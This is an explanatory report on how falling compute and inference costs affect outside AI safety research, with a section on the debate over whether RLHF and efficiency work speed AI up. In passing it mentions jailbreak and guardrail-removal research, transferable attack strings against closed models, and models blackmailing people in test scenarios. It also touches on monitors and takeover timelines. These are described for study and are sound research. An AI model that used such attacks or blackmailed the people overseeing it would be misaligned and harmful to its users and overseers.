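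The data on actual models are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best model available for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) is catching up with the best model at any price on a broad knowledge test. To compare models by training budget, they had to use the number of parameters as a rough substitute, and they call those data inconclusive. The gap by training budget may be constant or growing.

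In July 2026 some of the same researchers qualified the argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that if a performance measure has an upper limit, the gap between two developers eventually closes, even if one developer's compute grows exponentially faster. If the measure has no upper limit and grows reasonably smoothly, the gap closes only when the measure rises extremely slowly with compute C, more slowly than log(log C).

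Success rate has an upper limit, unlike the length of task a model can complete, and which kind of measure matters depends on the question. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Their scores on a test of single steps differ by less than one percentage point, but the first has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task without a mistake, and the second has the same chance on a 693-step task.

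Many dangers depend on a model reaching a threshold of capability. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the steps of making a pathogen, further improvement may add little to the harm. Fogelson and colleagues expect cheap models to reach such thresholds eventually, which would let outsiders study the danger but also let attackers exploit it. Models that can work unsupervised for weeks, and the failures that come with them, are more likely to remain confined to rich developers. Fogelson and colleagues also note that two models may misbehave equally often on a benchmark while the more capable one causes much more harm each time. An outsider who measures how often a cheap model misbehaves could therefore still underestimate the harm from frontier models.

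Gundlach and colleagues conclude from the early part of their curve, when the gap is large, that speeding up AI could help safety. If a careful organisation invested heavily and got far ahead, it would have more time for safety research before everyone else had equally strong models. This requires the leader to be careful, and it gives a small group a lot of power in the meantime. The argument also supports higher investment by one organisation, but a lasting increase in the efficiency gains that everyone shares would shorten the leader's head start.

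### Why testing the newest models gets dearer

The least realistic assumption in the model of Pilz, Heim and Brown is that people use only the models they have trained. An outside researcher can download an open-weight model or pay for access to a closed one. According to Fogelson and colleagues, open-weight models have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, a model six months behind corresponds to about a quarter of the leader's effective compute. A university team could never get that close to the frontier with its own training runs.

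Once someone else has paid for training, the outsider's main expense is inference. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but the cost of running the best models of the day rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

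Suppose an outside group has $10,000 a year, enough to run 1,000 test tasks on the best current model. Next year the same money would buy 5,000 to 10,000 tasks on a model that performs as well as this year's best, but only 56 to 333 on next year's best model. The access effect therefore makes the group's work on known dangers much cheaper, while its work on new ones gets more expensive.

Open-weight models were the cheapest choice at low and medium scores on the science test, but closed models had most of the highest scores. With cost held constant, scores improved only about half as fast, so rising spending explains the rest of the progress.

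The cost of an evaluation is the price per token times the number of tokens per task times the number of tasks. A lower price per token reduces only the first of these, and the newest models may not have lower prices. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices and adjusted them for the models' capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), while the average list price rose slightly. New models were more capable than the ones they replaced but cost about as much per token.

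A 40% fall is a 1.7-fold improvement, much less than 5- to 10-fold, and Zhu's index did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. Most of the faster estimates track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, whereas Zhu averages over the whole market. The estimates also cover different periods from Zhu's index. The faster estimates are more relevant to a researcher who can use any model that is good enough, but someone who has to test a particular new model pays its list price.

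Meanwhile, the number of tokens per task has gone up. Reasoning models use a lot of them, and agents use even more. *The Price of Progress* reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on a set of visual puzzles. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) explains that agents repeatedly feed the same context back into the model, which makes them much more expensive than a chat even when the provider charges less for repeated text.

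For example, suppose an agent adds 1,000 tokens to its record at every step and rereads the whole record each time. It will have read about 5 million tokens after 100 steps and about 20 million after 200. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the reading, so even if tokens became 40% cheaper, the reading would cost 2.4 times as much. Evaluators need longer tasks as models improve, because better models pass the short ones too easily for the results to show much about what they can do.

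Nobody therefore knows how fast the cost of a completed task is falling. Zhu cites an estimate that it has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. His own data neither establish nor rule out a fall after adjusting for quality. They rely on token counts measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and applied to all earlier months.

*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compared AI agents on data analysis tasks. At list prices on 6 October 2026, a task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, and $0.055, about 1/150 as much, with a model from the open-weight GLM family. Splitting the work among several agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the kind of model.

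At those prices, an outside group could run 3,000 tasks on GLM for the price of 20 on Astra. If a failure occurs in both models, the group can study it on GLM and use the 20 Astra tasks to check the result. If it occurs only in Astra, the GLM tasks will not reveal it, and a failure that happens once in a hundred tasks would probably not show up in the 20 Astra tasks either.

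## The CAIS cluster: what cheaper compute gives outside researchers

Many outside researchers run their experiments on compute that someone else has paid for. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, offers one of the best-known free clusters, with 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs for research on machine learning safety. By the end of 2024, about 350 researchers had used it and it had supported 109 papers, 77 of them that year, according to CAIS's *AISN #45* (2024).

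One of these papers showed an automated way to get past the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other models. Another described a lie detector that asks a model unrelated follow-up questions after a suspected lie. Pranav Gade and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining Meta's Llama 2 until it refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests. CAIS says the cluster's research would otherwise have cost too much, but Gade's project suggests that some of it would have been affordable without the cluster.

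The cluster is small by industry standards. Running every GPU all year would give 2.2 million GPU-hours, or at most an average of about 29,000 for each of the 77 papers from 2024. Training DeepSeek's V3 on the whole cluster would have taken 15 months even with chips as fast as DeepSeek's, and CAIS's are slower. One of Anthropic's week-long searches on a large open-weight model used 96 GPUs, three-eighths as many as CAIS has.

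### Who may use the cluster

In 2025, the Center for AI Safety closed its cluster's general application form, which was primarily for professors because capacity was limited. In September of that year, it accepted new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. According to the center's *Getting Started* guide as of July 2026, a new user needs a principal investigator, the senior researcher in charge of a project, to contact an administrator, so someone who works alone would find it hard to get access.

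The Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form* sets out the rules for using its cluster. A principal investigator with an approved project can add up to four collaborators, and the group can use as many GPU-hours as it can get. The scheduling software gives low priority to jobs that need many GPUs, and no job may run for more than 48 hours without special permission. In the weeks before conference deadlines, users may be unable to reserve GPUs.

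If experiments became ten times more efficient, a job that now takes 20 days would fit within the 48-hour limit, and the queue would shorten until people started running bigger experiments. New researchers would benefit only if CAIS also admitted more of them.

CAIS excludes projects that improve a model's general capabilities, even when the improvement would make the model safer. Efficiency gains on its cluster should therefore benefit only safety research, whereas gains inside an AI laboratory also benefit capability teams. But the rule is hard to apply. CAIS researchers found in 2024 that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability and training compute. The cluster also supported a paper showing that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A, and fixing that failure would probably make a model more capable.

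### Other free compute

CAIS has only a third more GPUs than the University at Albany, a state university in New York that offers researchers 192 A100s, according to its *AI Supercomputer Access Request* page. Other universities have much less. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI opened a cluster in autumn 2024 with 40 of the newer H100s, according to Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster*. The CAIS cluster is unusual mainly because it is reserved for safety research.

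The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), run from Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation, supports more research with fewer GPUs. On an ordinary cluster, a researcher studying a large model reserves GPUs, loads the model and keeps the GPUs until the work is done. NDIF loads the model once and lets many people send it short requests, some of which take a fraction of a second. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that makes this possible. A researcher writes code that reads or changes the numbers passing through the model, tests it locally on a small model, then sends the same code to the large one.

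NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists eight H200s and 24 older A40s. That is enough to offer Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1, though probably not both at once. Llama needs 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter and R1 needs 671 at one byte, while the eight H200s have about 1,130 in total. NDIF counts more than 110 papers that used the facility or its software, but the software also runs on researchers' own machines, so it is unclear how many of the papers used the facility.

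Access is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts it to people with a US affiliation or collaborator. A European counterpart, described in *eDIF* (2025), follows the same design. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, also gives authorised researchers free access to open-weight models it hosts.

The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute, provides money as well as compute. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each, and Amazon promised up to £5 million in cloud credits. A UK government press release from February 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, said a second round would open that summer. By August, the institute's page *The Alignment Project* said applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though the institute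 expects to make other academic grants.

AI companies also give compute to people they select. Each of Anthropic's safety fellows gets roughly $60,000 of compute for four months of work, according to Granted, a website that lists grants. This would pay for about 46 of the cheap automated searches on small models described earlier, but not for one large-model search, which costs around $82,000. The arrangement also ties the fellow's work to the company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also help fund the Alignment Project, so much of the free compute for outside researchers comes from companies whose models they might want to criticise.

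### What each kind of experiment needs

A tenfold efficiency gain would matter a great deal for some safety experiments and hardly at all for others. In the table below, the query price comes from *Same Context, Different Agents*, the GPU price is Jarvislabs' $4.59 an hour for an H200, and the training costs come from Pilz and colleagues. The table doubles their figure for a GPT-3-level model because a comparison needs two models.

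| Experiment | Published cost | After a tenfold gain | What would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying a closed model: 1,000 agent tasks on GPT-6 Astra | $8,460 | $846, if OpenAI passed it on | Rarer failures would show up |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | A few hundred dollars | A few tens of dollars | Little, since labour costs more |
| Examining a large open-weight model's internals: 40 hours on eight H200s | $1,470, or free through NDIF | $147 | More experiments, but the model must still fit in memory |
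| Changing how a model is pretrained: two models at GPT-3's level | $920,000 in 2022 | $92,000 | A research grant could cover it |
| Training at frontier scale: one model like GPT-4 | Up to $100 million in 2023 | $10 million | Still out of reach for nearly all outsiders |

Cheaper queries mostly help outside researchers by letting them run larger samples. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a thousand tasks. An outside group with $2,500 can run about 300 tasks on Astra, which gives it a 26% chance of seeing the failure at least once. At a tenth of the price, it could run 3,000 tasks, and the chance would rise to 95%. But the model's owner sets the price and may keep the savings, and the list prices Zhu collected do not fall for new models.

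Gade's experiment is a typical use of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. The experiment was already cheap. Cutting a $300 bill to $30 saves less than two hours' pay for a researcher at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid in its August study. Cheaper compute helps more with automated searches, which try about 150 methods, and with experiments on larger models.

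Work on a model's internals depends on memory as much as speed. A faster kernel would let NDIF answer more requests with the same eight H200s, but it would not let those GPUs hold a bigger model. That would require storing each parameter in fewer bytes or getting the same abilities from fewer parameters, and developers have made progress on both. But a researcher who wants to examine a particular model can't substitute a smaller one without checking that the same thing happens inside it.

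The largest change is in pretraining. Suppose a team wants to know whether removing all text about dangerous pathogens from the training data makes a model less able to help an attacker. To isolate the effect of the filtering, the team has to train one model on the full data and another on the filtered data. In 2022, a pair at GPT-3's level would have cost $920,000, roughly 70% of the Alignment Project's largest grant, £1 million (about $1.3 million). After a tenfold efficiency gain, an average grant would cover several pairs.

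Much of that gain has probably happened already. If training costs have fallen threefold a year since 2022, the pair now costs about $11,000. But the team would probably now want to study a model better than GPT-3. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that the gain may be smaller than tenfold on models of the size the team can afford.

The Alignment Project's entire £27 million first round would pay for about a third of the cost of training a frontier model such as GPT-4. If training became ten times cheaper, the same money would cover a few such models, with nothing left for research.

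### What money does not buy

An outside researcher couldn't examine the inside of GPT-6 Astra even with unlimited money. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models through interfaces that return answers but hide the activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, and gradients show how small changes to the model or its input would change the result. *eDIF* says this makes research on the mechanisms inside such models practically infeasible.

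Researchers can sometimes use compute to work around their lack of access to a closed model's internals. One team developed attacks on open-weight models, where it could see the gradients, and found that the same strings of text often broke the guardrails of closed models, including GPT-4. Cheaper compute lets researchers test more attacks on more models. But this approach finds only failures that open and closed models share, and a successful attack reveals little about why the closed model failed.

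Training checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saves during training, are another example. Comparing them can show when an unwanted behavior appeared. If a model began to deceive its users after a particular stage of training, the developer could change that stage. According to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, NDIF can load checkpoints as well as finished models, but only if a developer has released them. People outside the company can't reconstruct a closed model's checkpoints, however much they spend.

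Some safety work also depends on a company's production system. In a report from MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, hiring managers and research leads described work that nobody can study outside a frontier laboratory. For example, an engineer there might have to make a commercial model refuse more harmful requests without making it worse at coding or following instructions. An outsider can test a similar fix on an open-weight model but won't learn how it interacts with everything else the company is trying to improve.

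Outsiders need a company's consent for all of this. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees, and said Anthropic would do so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

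Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They couldn't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR may object to these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

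This is the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

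UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic because, unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. Critics quoted by NDTV worry about the evaluators' independence for that reason. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, though one source said Anthropic had since become more open.

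OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for a first phase of evaluations by four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger behind TheZvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company may be retreating from that pledge.

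Only six METR employees have the highest level of access at Anthropic, while about 350 researchers have used the CAIS cluster. METR can look for risks that nobody could find on a rented GPU, but other scientists can't repeat its work, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in the November assessment. If experiments became ten times cheaper, METR could run more of them, but its access would still depend on Anthropic.

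### Whether compute is the main limit

All this assumes that outside researchers would do much more if they had more compute. A survey published in 2023 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives some reason to doubt that. CSET asked more than 400 AI researchers what limited their work. More of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a constraint on which projects they took up, and as a priority if they had more money. They also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute.

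Academics reported about as much hardware use as people in industry, and most did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for a company. But the researchers who used the most compute worried most about not having enough, and they more often wanted to spend extra money on it. CSET therefore warns that large public computing facilities could widen existing inequalities, since the people best placed to use them already use a lot of compute.

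The survey is old and covered AI researchers in general. Since then, the models that safety researchers want to study have become much larger, and agents have made each test more expensive. Someone who was content with one GPU in 2022 may now need eight just to load a model. The survey's finding about heavy users probably applies to more people now.

More recent evidence also suggests that a lack of people limits safety research. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and found a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Even an organisation with enough money can't expand quickly, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. Organisations therefore hire people who need little help and turn away promising ones who need more.

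These interviews can't settle whether talent or compute is scarcer. MATS asked about hiring, so it heard about hiring problems, and it has a stake in the answer because it trains junior researchers. It describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions. A professor whose computing job is stuck in the CAIS queue before a conference deadline would describe a shortage of compute, and CAIS restricted applications because its capacity was limited.

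Both accounts are probably right, but about different experiments. Fine-tuning and work on small models already cost only a few hundred dollars, so researchers who know what to test are scarcer than GPUs. For pretraining experiments and long agent tasks on the newest models, even an excellent team may have to give up on a question because it can't afford enough runs. The best use of extra money would then depend on the project, so the Alignment Project's combination of salaries, compute and advice from the AI Security Institute's researchers seems sensible.

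Automation could make senior people even scarcer. The people MATS interviewed said that experienced engineers get much more out of AI agents than juniors do, because they notice when the agents' code is badly designed. Juniors often accept it, and somebody then has to rewrite it. Cheaper compute could therefore let an outside group run many agents and do far more than before if it has one good senior researcher, but without one the group might mostly produce more results that nobody can check.

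The organisations expect to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. If they stop hiring juniors, cheap agents will help today's senior researchers, but the organisations will not be training their successors. One partial remedy MATS suggests is to give trainees access to shared compute clusters and large codebases, where they can practise the engineering that laboratories do.

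## The dispute over RLHF: can work that speeds AI up be good for safety?

A faster kernel that lets a university team run more safety experiments may also bring dangerous AI closer. AI safety researchers were arguing about this kind of tradeoff years before AI systems could write kernels. Their main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method some of them had developed partly for safety, which also made language models far more useful.

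### How RLHF became the test case

After pretraining, a language model can continue a text but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. To change that with RLHF, people compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one each time. A separate reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The developer then has the language model write many more answers and trains it to produce answers like those the reward model scores highly.

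Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a first step towards methods in which AI systems help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, and the bank UBS estimated that two months later it had 100 million monthly users. Google and Microsoft began to race each other, and some people in AI safety thought their own colleagues had helped start the race.

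*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) defends work on RLHF. Christiano argues that researchers can rarely make progress on hard alignment problems before they have solved the easy ones. Few people will study the subtle ways RLHF might fail if nobody has built it and models still have cruder faults. Building it also tests predictions about those failures and gives researchers practice in turning theory into working systems. Some critics say RLHF merely covers up a model's problems. Christiano replies that developers would otherwise cover them up with cruder fixes, and that researchers can still train models without RLHF. But he doesn't think improving RLHF is automatically good for safety.

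*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that anyone who gives unaligned AI more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe should regard faster public progress as obviously bad, and should accept it only when the case for it is overwhelming. It adds that people will find plausible excuses for capability research because it already brings money and prestige, and that one group can go ahead even if every other group disagrees. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, answered that the safety researchers he knew felt the opposite pressure, including guilt about contributing to the problem.

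### Whether others would have done it anyway

Christiano thinks RLHF mattered little to AI companies' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. As RLHF became more valuable, other people would have developed it. He guesses that his work at OpenAI shortened timelines by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he credited RLHF with most of its success. He argued that between GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022, the only other capability-focused laboratory to set up RLHF was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT as a conversational assistant and made it easy to try at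 a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was only 2 to 5% of it. Christiano then guessed that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into advanced AI. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, Christiano's range corresponds to an efficiency gain of 5 to 23%, and Habryka's to a gain of 50 to 130%.

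There is some evidence on what RLHF added. OpenAI trained one version of its GPT-3.5 models to imitate the answers reviewers rated highest, and the next version with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons showing a real but modest difference, though the two versions may also have been trained on different data. Habryka later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he considered too badly behaved to sell. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If they were right, the substitutes for RLHF were much worse than Christiano thought, at least when users tried to provoke the model.

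The Conjecture reply also disputes the claim that somebody always picks up a good idea quickly. For a few years before the technique became widely known and laboratories trained models to use it, a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew that models do better when they write out their reasoning. If every safety researcher excused a small acceleration because others would soon cause it anyway, the accelerations would add up.

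How much safety researchers speed up AI depends on how many of them there are. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hobbhahn and Räuker estimate that about one AI paper in a hundred concerns safety. They say alignment researchers might accidentally develop more efficient training techniques, among other things. They also warn that safety researchers may speed up AI disproportionately, because they take a particular interest in very advanced systems.

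Conjecture's other argument is that early gains compound, so a small step now brings catastrophe much closer. Shah objected that this doesn't follow if capability, C, grows exponentially. By the date-shift formula, a gain of a given size brings every later level forward by the same amount of time, however early it comes. The argument works better if growth is hyperbolic, for instance at a rate k·C², where k is a constant. Capability then becomes infinite after a finite time T = 1/(k·C), and multiplying C by m cuts the remaining time to T/m. A 1% gain ten years before that point brings it forward by 36 days, while the same gain one year before brings it forward by less than four days. Nobody in the discussion showed that AI progress follows such a curve, though self-sustaining acceleration would look something like it.

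The replaceability argument applies better to efficiency work than to RLHF. A laboratory can see the effect of slow kernels in its computing bill, and it pays engineers to find and fix them. A safety researcher who speeds one up has probably moved the gain forward by months at most. Gains that people would never have found without automation are an exception.

If others would have developed RLHF anyway, the benefits of the work are smaller too. In another thread under Christiano's post, a commenter argued that this would make the work neutral at best. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that most science makes a difference this way. For efficiency work, it also matters who gains. If Google already has a fast kernel and keeps it private, an outsider who publishes an equally fast one makes experiments cheaper for other outsiders without helping Google.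 Publishing a method that no laboratory has found yet is much harder to defend on these grounds.

### Whether faster progress prevents a sudden jump

An overhang is a stock of unused resources that developers could suddenly apply to AI. Christiano would much rather that training runs cost $10 billion than $1 billion when AI becomes able to transform the economy. If companies could raise at most $100 billion for one run, they could quickly scale up a hundredfold from $1 billion, but only tenfold from $10 billion. He also thinks that avoiding RLHF would have hidden how capable the models already were, so people would have reacted later and more abruptly.

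Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject the hardware version of this argument in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, an answer on the book's website. The hope was that if the smartest AI always needed a large share of the world's chips, no breakthrough could suddenly produce thousands of fast AIs. They reply that an AI running on that many chips might itself discover algorithms that let a thousand smarter systems run on the same chips. There is a lot of room for such discoveries, since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. If the chips are needed for training, they become free to run many copies of the AI as soon as training ends.

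Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that working with stronger AI as early as possible teaches anyone to align it. They think alignment takes serial effort, meaning steps that must be taken one after another. They add that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, then rushed to build far more computing hardware. His rush is a reason to doubt that the argument motivated him, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Their point about algorithms is stronger, because it implies that using all the available hardware can leave a larger overhang in software.

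*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post, works out what a software overhang might do. It defines capability as a sum:

capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

An explosive takeoff begins when the sum reaches a fixed level. Each term can grow only so much further, so developers who reach that level by spending more will leave more software improvements undiscovered, which automated researchers can then find very quickly.

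Higher spending also gives a developer more of these researchers. In the post's calculations, a developer that spends 100 times as much on training trains a model ten times larger on ten times as much data. The training cluster can then run ten times as many copies of the finished model. The post assumes that research output grows with the square root of the number of copies, so software improves about 3.2 times as fast.

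When investment rises three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. Without the effect of the extra copies, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. The post concludes that pausing software work could make takeoff faster, and that software efficiency work could be good for safety even though it increases capability. This partly contradicts Christiano, since here the larger budget causes the faster jump.

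These numbers come from parameters that the author calls partly arbitrary, in a post that took 33 hours and that the author warns may be wrong in important ways. The model leaves out the safety research lost when takeoff starts earlier. A commenter also pointed out that technical limits determine the speed only if nobody is in control, and that a pause might help people gain control.

Even if the argument is right, it doesn't support every efficiency gain. Suppose a laboratory trains the model that starts the takeoff on 100,000 chips, which can then run 10,000 copies of it. If training becomes twice as efficient, 50,000 chips are enough, but they can run only 5,000 copies. If inference becomes twice as efficient instead, the original chips can run 20,000 copies. A kernel that speeds up both equally leaves the number at 10,000. Better training methods may then make the jump smaller, while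 more efficient inference, which helps outside researchers most, would make it larger. The calculation counts only the chips used for training, and a large laboratory would have others.

### Whether safety research needs more capable models

Christiano expects most effective safety work to come when people have systems that are close to dangerous, because researchers can then observe deception and similar failures directly. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a major reason it exists is to do safety research on frontier models. If they are right, better experiments may justify some acceleration.

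Hobbhahn and Räuker compare building stronger models just to test safety techniques with gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. They consider even controlled acceleration of this kind rather dangerous because the model or the method might leak.

A study posted on LessWrong in 2026 tested the claim against published research. It compared two hypotheses. The first is that safety progress depends on frontier capability because important failures and techniques appear only in the best models. The second is that safety progress is largely independent of the frontier, and researchers can make it with theory or older models. The author used three annual reviews of the field to collect 521 papers and posts from 2019 to 2025, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rate how much each one's central result depended on a frontier model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored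 477 of them.

A paper counted as dependent only if its main result required a frontier model. It counted as assisted if a weaker model was enough to establish the result but a better one made it stronger. The most cited papers in the table are those with at least 45.8 citations a year.

| Role of frontier models | All scored work | Most cited | From frontier laboratories | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
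| Not needed | 64.4% | 44.8% | 47.3% | 70.7% |
| Helpful | 32.9% | 47.9% | 46.6% | 28.2% |
| Necessary | 2.7% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 1.1% |

Frontier models were therefore often useful but rarely necessary, even in the most cited work. Their role varied a lot by subject. None of the 43 theoretical papers needed a frontier model, and 86.5% of the papers on models' internals did not use one. Research on controlling and monitoring AI systems had the highest share of papers that needed one, at 8.9%, presumably because a weak model can do little to evade its monitors.

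Some of the ratings are unreliable. The author checked ten by hand and agreed with five, though the others differed by only one level on the four-level scale. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor the author rated any of the ten papers as frontier-dependent, so nobody has checked the rarest and most important category. Rewording the instructions to favour the first hypothesis still put only 5% of a 100-paper sample in that category. More than half of the scored work dates from 2025, and citations are a poor measure of importance. The study also couldn't include unpublished work inside laboratories, where dependence on frontier models should be most common.

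A deeper problem is that the models behind the frontier change every year. The study rated a paper on models blackmailing people in test scenarios as "assisted" partly because DeepSeek-R1, which wasn't a frontier model, did so in 79% of trials. But nobody had a model like R1 in 2019. The share of work that didn't need frontier models fell from 88% in 2019–2022 to 61% in 2023, about when capable chatbots became available. The study is good evidence that researchers can work a year or two behind the frontier, but it provides little evidence about what they would have learned if progress had stopped at GPT-2.

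Most published safety research needs models that are capable but no longer the best, and falling costs make such models affordable. This is a fairly good argument for efficiency work and weakens the use of safety to justify a bigger frontier model. The most cited papers were also more likely to test both open and closed models (72%, against 64% overall), so cheaper inference across many models should help. It would be less useful for the few questions that require the newest model.

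### Whether time now is worth less than time later

Finally, Christiano thinks faster progress now leads to slower progress later, because the easy improvements will be gone while chip production, investment and training people still take time. Speeding AI up by a year today might bring powerful AI forward by only half a year. The field would lose a year to prepare at today's level of capability and get half a year back at a higher level, when safety research is more useful and governments pay more attention.

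Let b be the part of the year that comes back, and let w be the value of a later year compared with one now. The trade is worth making if

b · w > 1

With b = 0.5, a later year has to be worth more than twice a present one. Christiano thinks most early safety work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe. But in the same 2023 discussion, he said faster progress had probably switched from helpful to harmful around GPT-3. The Conjecture authors would put the switch at about GPT-2, so they and Christiano disagreed less about the present than their posts suggest.

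The weak point is b. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies technological trends, described preliminary data in which a large advance had no apparent effect on how fast a technology improved afterwards. If AI is similar, b is close to zero and the lost year is never regained. The dataset was small and the researcher had done no rigorous statistics, so this is only weak evidence.

For some efficiency gains, b could be close to 1. A kernel can't run faster than its chip allows, so an engineer who doubles its speed today leaves less room for later speedups. Suppose an engineer doubles the efficiency of training now instead of in two years. Models due in those two years arrive up to three months early, while later models arrive when they would have anyway. Safety researchers get more time with the earlier models without losing any time before the later ones.

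A commenter on the Conjecture reply gave two conditions for work that speeds AI up to be good for safety. It must be almost certain that somebody would find the gain anyway, and finding it early must not attract investment or lead to further discoveries. Automated engineering makes the second condition hard to meet, because a better model can do more AI research.

The value of w has also changed since 2023. By late 2026, Christiano reportedly thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. If that is roughly right, the valuable later period has already begun, and his argument is now a reason to slow down. If his estimate is a decade too early, the argument still gives some support to faster progress now.

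### When standing still is dangerous

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, offer a more general defence of speed. They consider technology as a whole, and catastrophes that kill everyone or permanently ruin human life. Suppose the yearly risk of such a catastrophe, δ, depends on the level of technology, A. The total risk, X, is then

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

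and the probability of surviving forever is e^(−X). The term dA/dt is the speed of progress. Going through a dangerous stretch twice as fast halves the risk from that stretch, because people spend half as long in it. Standing still is fatal in the end. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have an even chance of lasting 693 years and no chance of lasting forever.

Faster growth can also make each level of technology safer. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that risk may therefore rise at first and fall later, even if new technology always adds danger when policy stays the same. In their example, the yearly risk is 0.1% now and the long-run chance of survival is 65%. Jumping ten years ahead removes the risk of those ten years and raises the chance of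 survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

This requires several assumptions. The yearly risk has to fall towards zero quickly enough, since otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed. In the version with policy, a planner trades off safety against consumption optimally, and the value of extra consumption has to fall fast enough as people get richer. Most importantly for AI, everything that affects risk has to speed up together.

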